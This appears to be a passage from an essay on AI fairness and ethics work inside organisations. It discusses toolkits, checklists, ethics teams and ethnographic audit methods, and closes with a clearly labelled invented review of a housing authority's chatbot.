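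Widder's main contrast is with a woman of colour who worked on virtual reality software that gave users white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for features to help people with one hand. She first cited research on the business benefits of diversity, then explained how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. Her colleagues told her nobody had asked for these features, and the team made the hands grey.

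Widder concludes that ethics work gains respect by becoming quantitative and automated, while concerns rooted in personal experience get less respect. The interviews make this plausible, but the virtual reality case is an imperfect example because outside research also failed to persuade the company. The company may have cared mainly about requests from paying customers. If so, better numbers would have helped only if they measured demand.

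A company with millions of users also has good reason to ask for numbers, because it needs to know whether a complaint describes one person's bad luck or a fault that affects thousands. Several of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees wanted help with this. But small groups of users rarely provide much data. A researcher working on chatbots said her team tested with eight or ten people at a time, and a sample that small will often include nobody with one hand. If the company waits for statistical evidence before it studies such users, it may never collect any. It can sensibly use a complaint like the one about white hands to decide what to measure next, and sometimes to fix an obvious fault without measuring it.

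Widder acknowledges that Buolamwini and Gebru's figures on facial analysis were influential, and wants companies to keep measuring. The paper proposes "humble technical practices", which make the limits of a measurement clear. A model card could, for example, list the groups that nobody tested or consulted.

### Changes in company teams

Early fairness work often depended on volunteers. Studies since 2023 have described more official jobs, internal procedures and steering committees, according to the 2026 review. Much of the evidence for this change comes from interviews with different people in different years, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. The review's authors all wrote studies that it covers, and several work at Microsoft, so they know the subject well but are not independent of it.

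Official ethics jobs have not always been secure. Widder recalls that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 while she was trying to publish a paper on the risks of large language models, and that Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams. Microsoft said it had moved staff into product teams. This can bring them closer to decisions, but it may also mean they report to a manager whose main target is a launch date. The effect depends on whether anyone outside the product team can still delay a release.

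Procedures also do not guarantee that staff will be interested. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers attended governance and project meetings at a technology organisation during 2023. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more pressing problem was staff who felt disconnected from the process or resisted it. The researchers warn against generalising from this one organisation. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) interviewed people in a wider range of roles and places. The interviewees defined fairness inconsistently and reported little involvement by senior managers, and many of their projects had no formal techniques for ensuring fairness.

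### Do toolkits and checklists change products?

Defenders of checklists can reply that a prompt helps even someone with little power. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. Widder cites their finding that people saw career risks in raising fairness problems, but that a checklist could make these problems easier to raise. An employee who asks "Which groups could this harm?" may look obstructive, but she is only doing her job if the question is on a form that every team must complete.

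A checklist has to fit the work of the team using it. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), a study of how teams measure a system's performance separately for each group, points out that people may ignore or misuse tools that conflict with their routines and incentives. General questions on a checklist can also be too vague to answer. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examined this problem by studying how practitioners adapt a checklist to their own products. According to the 2026 review, data scientists and product managers rewrote items and built them into their existing tools. Many of these teams lack the time to do this.

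Some tests have led to changes. One team interviewed by Holstein and colleagues had image-captioning software that often labelled female doctors as nurses. A developer credited a carefully built test set with revealing the bias, which the team traced to imbalances in its training data. The team then replaced both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional".

This fix resembles the switch to grey hands, since both teams removed a detail instead of getting it right. Removing the detail was a better choice for the captions, because a vague description is usually less harmful than one that demotes a woman because of her sex. Grey hands didn't help users who wanted hands like their own. Both changes would have looked like complete successes on a metric that counted wrong labels or white hands.

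These examples show that measurement can affect a product, but not how often it does. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good for learning why a developer ignored a warning. But people who have adopted a checklist may overestimate its effect, and those who abandoned it may never volunteer for a study. A large company could find out more by introducing a checklist to a random half of its product teams first, then comparing how many teams in each half changed their data, model or launch date.

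## Using anthropology and sociology to review AI systems in organisations

Most of the evidence about fairness tools inside companies comes from interviews, and an organisational review can also begin with them. But people leave things out when they describe their own work. An officer who collects overdue rent may describe the procedure in the staff manual, while a reviewer who sits beside her for a week sees that she rings the tenant's sister first. Anthropologists and sociologists have methods for finding differences between how people describe their work and how they do it, and several researchers want organisations to use these methods to review AI systems.

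### Five methods

In participant observation, the core method of ethnography, a reviewer spends days or months in a workplace, joins in some of the work and takes notes on what happens. The reviewer also interviews people to learn the reasons for what they do. To trace a decision, such as the threshold for a flag, the reviewer follows it back through emails, minutes and old versions of the software. The reviewer can also check a sample of real cases against the written rules to see whether practice follows procedure.

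The term "studying up" comes from the anthropologist Laura Nader. In a 1972 essay, *Up the Anthropologist*, she urged colleagues who mostly studied people with little power to study officials and executives too. In a review of an AI system, studying up means shadowing the manager who bought the system as well as the clerk who uses it.

| Method | Question it answers | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
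| Participant observation | What do people do, including things they no longer notice? | Dated field notes |
| Interviews | Why do they do it, and what worries them? | Transcripts |
| Tracing a decision | Who made this choice, and what did they reject? | A timeline with a document for each step |
| Comparing procedure with practice | Where does daily work depart from the rules? | A list of departures, with counts |
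| Studying up | Who can change or stop the system, and what do they gain from it? | Notes on managers, buyers and vendors |

*Nose to Glass* (2020) argues that research on responsible AI has relied too heavily on interviews with individuals from many companies. Because AI development is teamwork, observation and documents could also show what happens between colleagues. The essay acknowledges that gatekeepers at AI laboratories can keep researchers out. Nader had encountered the same difficulty in studying powerful people generally, and recommended using documents and interviews where observation was impossible.

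### What developers left out of expert systems

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork in American AI laboratories in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Developers there were building expert systems, typically by interviewing a specialist and turning the answers into if-then rules for a program to apply. Forsythe found that they treated knowledge as explicit and held in one person's head. They left out what people know from working together, such as whom to ask about an odd case or which rule everyone ignores.

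The developers described their own jobs in a similar way. When Forsythe asked about their work, they talked about solving problems and writing programs, but tended not to count the meetings, teaching and maintenance that filled much of their time.

Forsythe's findings suggest that at least one reviewer should come from outside the design team and know how to do fieldwork, because developers are unlikely to question assumptions they all share. Her later work suggests that this person also needs some control over the design. She studied a project to build a program that explained migraine to patients. Ethnographers on the project had observed consultations and talked to patients, but the prototype still mostly presented the doctors' view.

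Her evidence comes from a few laboratories and an older technology. Developers of current models seldom write the rules by hand, but a model trained on an organisation's records can have the same gap if staff never wrote down what they knew.

### How small departures become normal

Sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch explains why insiders can miss a danger they have measured and discussed. Seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather, and the space shuttle broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. After working through NASA's records and interviewing participants, Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed safety rules, although she had at first expected to find that they had knowingly broken them.

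Engineers first saw heat damage to a seal after a flight in 1981. They investigated, decided that the remaining margin was large enough and classed the risk as acceptable. More flights came back with damaged seals, and each safe return made the damage look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which repeated small departures from a standard come to seem acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. They could not support their advice with the kind of data NASA expected, and managers overruled them.

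The same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a company allows unsafe replies in up to 1 per cent of test conversations. It launches one version at 1.2 per cent because a fix is nearly ready, the next at 1.5 per cent because nobody complained about the last one, and a third at 2 per cent. Each version is only slightly worse than the last, but the third has twice the permitted rate. A reviewer therefore has to go back to the original standard and examine every exception since. Someone who approved the earlier exceptions is a poor choice of reviewer, although the reviewer will need that person's help to understand them.

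Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Organisations often depart from their rules, usually without harm, and sometimes because the rule is bad. A list of departures counts as a finding only when the reviewer can say which ones remove a protection and what could happen as a result.

### Reviews tied to a launch or a grant

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose an audit that a company's own staff carry out while a product is in development. Most of the paper's authors worked at Google. The audit has five stages:

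1. Scoping: auditors examine the intended use and ask whom it could harm.
2. Mapping: they list the people involved, interview them and start a table of possible failures.
3. Artifact collection: they gather documents on the data, model and design, and can make the product team write any that are missing.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
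5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs with the engineers.

The mapping stage includes an "ethnographic field study", which Raji and colleagues justify partly by citing the abstraction error. In practice, it would involve interviewing people close to development and collecting documents from them. Such an audit at Duke's hospital might have shown how the designers of Sepsis Watch planned the nurses' phone calls, but not how nurses actually made them.

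The auditors advise the company's leaders, who make the final decision. Raji and colleagues say that a project "may be stalled or even cancelled", but they set no level of risk at which this must happen. They tried the method only on an invented consultancy and its two clients. In that exercise, a photo booth that detects smiles could go ahead with more varied training data and a screen asking for permission, while a child-abuse screening tool might be cancelled. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), which compares assurance frameworks, rates this one as relatively mature on auditing, but the rating is better evidence of a sound written procedure than of good results.

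Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has more leverage, because an AI institute there withholds certain research grants until the review is over. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues created it because American research ethics boards protect study participants and generally don't consider a study's wider effects on society (*ESR*, 2021).

Applicants write a page or more on the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and say how their design will reduce them. At least two academics read each proposal that the institute wants to fund. The panel includes anthropologists and sociologists, but they review documents and do no fieldwork. If the reviewers have concerns, the applicants have to respond, sometimes more than once. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

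In the first year the panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones. It eventually supported all 41, so nobody knows whether the institute would have followed a recommendation to reject. In a survey of the small projects, 58 per cent of respondents said the review had influenced their design. The effect appeared smaller in interviews, where four of 16 researchers could name a specific change and six expected the review to affect their project later. Another said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

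Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of what applicants thought or did beforehand, and a few had applied because they liked the idea of a review. A more useful figure is that, for 26 of the 35 small proposals, the outside panel raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned, though some of these risks may have been minor.

The remedies could also be weak. One team wanted to measure stress at work with sensors and recognised that oppressive employers might use them for surveillance. After talks with the panel, the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. This might influence other researchers, but it would not stop an employer from misusing the sensors.

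Stanford was still running the review in late 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024). A company could copy the review's main feature by withholding something a product team wants, such as new staff, until the team completes a review.

### Recording decisions as developers make them

Version control software usually records every change to the code, but not the discussion that led to it. *Capturing the Unobservable in AI Development* (Wu, 2024) proposes an "ethnographic audit trail" to record these discussions. A social scientist would join an AI laboratory, attend its meetings and take part in some tasks. They would log, in order, what the developers considered, what they rejected and who influenced the choice. They would discuss findings with the team along the way, and auditors could later use the log as evidence.

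The proposal is based on three months Wu spent with a foundation that trains diplomats. The foundation's laboratory was building software to summarise international conferences. The developers consulted a linguist, who divided conversations into questions and answers, and a debater, who divided answers into main points and supporting facts. The software summarised sessions in that form. An experienced reporter told the developers that she only needed to know what new things speakers had said. The code would show which idea of a good summary the developers had adopted, but not whose idea it was or what the alternatives were.

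The laboratory's manager worried that the software might confuse a politician's personal view with a country's official position, and he treated this as a performance problem. Wu argues that it was also an ethical one, because the software could mislead users about what a government had said. An ethnographer can help developers notice when a performance problem is also an ethical one, but has no more authority to stop a launch than most ethics staff in technology companies.

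Wu says the audit trail "has yet to be tested". The case study shows that fieldwork can recover the history of a design, but not that this history helps an auditor or improves the product. Wu was also a paid intern at the foundation and worked on the summaries, so part of the log would have covered his own decisions. His programming skills helped him gain access.

*'We have opened a can of worms'* (2024) describes a closer partnership, called collaborative ethnography. For about eight months, social scientists met regularly with data scientists who were building a detector for online misinformation. The data scientists explained each step, and the two groups drew diagrams of the points where a different choice would have changed the results. They also wrote up the findings together, so the data scientists could correct mistakes.

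One such choice was how to label claims on which fact-checking organisations disagreed. The detector learned from these organisations' verdicts, which sometimes conflict, and its accuracy score is calculated as if the developers' labels were correct. The joint team recommended that developers publish such assumptions with their models, and it released the code for its own data collection.

The partnership had no power over the technical project's schedule. The data scientists accepted many of the criticisms but considered them outside the project's original scope. They published their first papers as planned, without the findings, which came out later. The equivalent in a company would be finishing the review after the launch.

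### Searching a hiring process for hazards

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* takes less time and covers the whole process, including parts that involve no AI. Analysts first draw a diagram of the process, then look for ways each part could treat people unfairly, rate each hazard by impact and likelihood, and propose a change.

The researchers tried this on hiring at a machinery manufacturer and at a school within a Swiss university. Three human resources staff described the procedures and later judged the results. Two analysts found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school. The hazards included job descriptions written to suit a favoured candidate, unstructured interviews, and interview questions written by the same language model that candidates might use to prepare.

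Each analyst first worked alone, and only 13 of the 29 hazards appeared on both lists. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals a wildlife count missed, and their method suggests about 17 hazards in each organisation, two or three more than the analysts found. The method assumes that every hazard is equally easy to spot. Some are surely harder, and both analysts would tend to miss those, so the true number is probably higher. A single reviewer would probably miss many of an organisation's hazards.

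The staff corrected some of the findings. The analysts thought nobody at the school checked whether hiring followed the rules, but a manager there said a professorship could not get its final signatures if a step was missing. Staff also mentioned a "messy world around these processes", meaning personnel cases that the diagram left out. The analysts had relied on what people told them, and observation might have revealed both points earlier.

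The method gives analysts no power to stop anything. At the manufacturer, the human resources director agreed that a CV's layout could sway a reviewer but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal. Nobody has yet implemented the proposed changes and measured the results. The researchers, some of whom had developed the method themselves, did not consult any job candidates.

### An invented review of a housing chatbot

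In this invented case, a housing authority with 9,000 homes plans to use a chatbot to take repair requests and discuss rent arrears. The vendor reports that the chatbot assigned the correct urgency category to 94 per cent of 1,000 old messages from the authority's website. The launch is four months away.

The reviewers are an outside researcher with fieldwork training and an internal auditor who had no part in buying the chatbot. They report to the authority's board and have six weeks, or 60 working days between them.

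| Task | Days |
|---|---|
| Shadow call handlers, including on the Monday after a cold weekend | 8 |
| Shadow arrears officers, including when rent falls due | 6 |
| Travel with repair workers | 4 |
| Sit with the staff who schedule repairs | 3 |
| Attend meetings between managers and the vendor | 3 |
| Sit with a welfare adviser | 1 |
| Interview 20 tenants, including some in arrears and some who avoid the website | 10 |
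| Compare records | 12 |
| Check the findings with staff and tenants, and write the report | 13 |

For repairs, the reviewers compare call recordings, urgency codes, workers' notes and completion dates for the same jobs. For arrears, they compare the written procedure with phone logs, letters, payment plans and referrals to court. They also trace the purchase through board papers and emails to find out what problem managers wanted to solve.

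The five traps give them questions to ask.

| Trap | Questions |
|---|---|
| Solutionism | Do tenants wait because nobody answers the phone, or because there are too few plumbers? |
| Ripple effect | Will managers cut the call handlers who now catch mistakes? Will tenants learn which words get a faster repair? |
| Formalism | Do tenants in arrears mainly want equal treatment, or a chance to explain before anyone threatens them? |
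| Portability | Did the vendor design the chatbot for landlords with different tenants, languages or legal duties? |
| Framing | Does the test follow a request until the repair is finished, and does it count tenants who give up? |

Under the authority's rules, a broken boiler is an emergency if a baby or a seriously ill person lives in the home. The reviewers shadow the call handlers and notice that the handlers always ask about this. They listen to 200 recorded calls about heating. Handlers treated 50 as emergencies, and in 35 of those the tenant mentioned the baby or the illness only when asked. A chatbot that relied on the tenant's first message would miss 70 per cent of these emergencies. The vendor's test could not have detected this, because its labels depended only on what tenants had typed.

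The arrears files contain a different problem. Officers must phone a tenant before sending a letter that threatens court action. As their caseloads grew, they skipped the call in 5 per cent of cases three years ago, 15 per cent the year after and 35 per cent last year. Most now think two unanswered texts are enough. A manager told the vendor that this was the procedure, so the chatbot will request the letter for every tenant who leaves two messages unanswered, without a call.

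Before the fieldwork began, the board agreed on what would delay or end the launch.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The chatbot misses more than 2 per cent of emergencies | Delay the repairs service until it passes a new test |
| Tenants cannot reach a person within ten minutes | Delay both services |
| The chatbot can trigger a court letter before an officer has spoken to the tenant | Delay the arrears service until the vendor removes this step |
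| Repairs are slow mainly because there are too few workers | End the repairs service and reconsider the budget |
| The authority will not keep enough officers to take over difficult arrears cases | End the arrears service |
| The vendor refuses access to the chatbot's logs | End the contract |

Both services are therefore delayed. The vendor can fix the boiler problem quickly by having the chatbot ask who lives in the home, but the new test has to be larger. Even if the chatbot missed none of 50 emergencies, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6 per cent. It would have to identify about 150 emergencies in a row correctly to support a limit of 2 per cent.

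Most of the counting in this example is ordinary desk work, and the shadowing mainly helped the reviewers decide what to count. An experienced call handler on the project team might have pointed out the boiler problem on the first day. If the authority can't afford a six-week review, it should at least put someone like that on the team and listen to them.

### Cost, small samples and confidentiality

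Fieldwork is slow, and delaying a system can also do harm. The housing review fits into the four months before the planned launch, but if the board then delayed a chatbot that would have worked well, tenants would keep waiting on the phone. Wu accepts that ethnographic audit trails need more resources than standard metrics and suggests them for new, fast-moving or high-stakes uses. Fairness hazard analysis needs much less from an organisation's staff. In the study, they gave the researchers a two-hour session, some answers by email and a feedback session of up to two hours. An organisation could start with this analysis and send observers only to the steps where a mistake would be serious. It could also do the fieldwork before it signs a contract, when changes are cheaper.

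The objection about small samples is partly right. A reviewer who watches 25 cases has a 93 per cent chance of seeing a practice that occurs in one in ten cases, but only a 22 per cent chance if it occurs in one in a hundred. Observation is therefore better for discovering common habits than for finding rare disasters, and it gives unreliable estimates of how often something happens. The reviewers in the housing example learned from a few days of shadowing that handlers asked about babies, but needed 200 recordings to measure how much this mattered.

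Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Wu could not publish the foundation's code and other technical materials because the research was still under way, so readers cannot check all of his account. Staff also need protection. Virginia's pretrial officers told an outside researcher how they adjusted answers that went into a risk score, and they might not have told someone who reported to their manager. Reviewers can promise to keep their notes private and to describe practices without naming people, but they need to state the exceptions beforehand, such as learning that a child is in danger. Removing names may not help much in an office with three arrears officers, because people could still be identified.

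### Independence, transfer and power

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. Outside reviewers have more freedom but often less access. The housing authority compromises by pairing an insider with an outsider, which works only if the project manager controls neither their pay nor their report. Publishing the report would also help, because the board would have to explain why it had ignored a finding.

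Findings from one workplace may not apply in another. The two hiring processes provide a small test. The researchers sorted the hazards into 11 categories, eight of which appeared in both organisations. The same analysts studied both, so some of the similarity may reflect what they were used to looking for. Still, the overlap suggests that reviewers elsewhere can draw useful questions from one organisation's list of hazards, as long as they don't assume the answers will be the same.

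Participation can also become a formality. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the city's welfare model before anyone had tested it for bias, and the city carried on. Stanford's panel included no representatives of affected communities in its first year. Raji and colleagues want marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, but do not say what happens if those groups oppose the project.

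The housing authority could give a paid panel of tenants the right to delay the chatbot's launch by two months and to require the board to answer the panel's objections in public. A veto is harder to justify, because a panel of ten people may not represent the other tenants, some of whom might welcome a service that answers at midnight. But if the panel can't delay anything, the authority should call the process consultation and not claim that tenants helped to decide.

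### Does this kind of review reduce harm?

Nobody appears to have tested any of these five proposals by comparing reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones. *Auditing of AI* (2024) notes that AI auditing does not yet have well-established standards, so two organisations that claim to have audited a system may have done quite different things.

Raji and colleagues point to industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, where internal audits have a long record of controlling risk. This is encouraging, but the audits may work partly because those industries also have regulators who can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug.

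A fairly cheap study could at least test whether fieldwork finds problems that other reviews miss. Two teams would review the same 30 systems before launch, one using documents and technical tests, the other also spending ten days with staff and users. Each team would list the problems it expected, and independent assessors would check a year later which ones had occurred. The results would be incomplete, because the teams would have to report any serious danger immediately, and if the organisation then fixed it, nobody could be sure that the harm would have happened.
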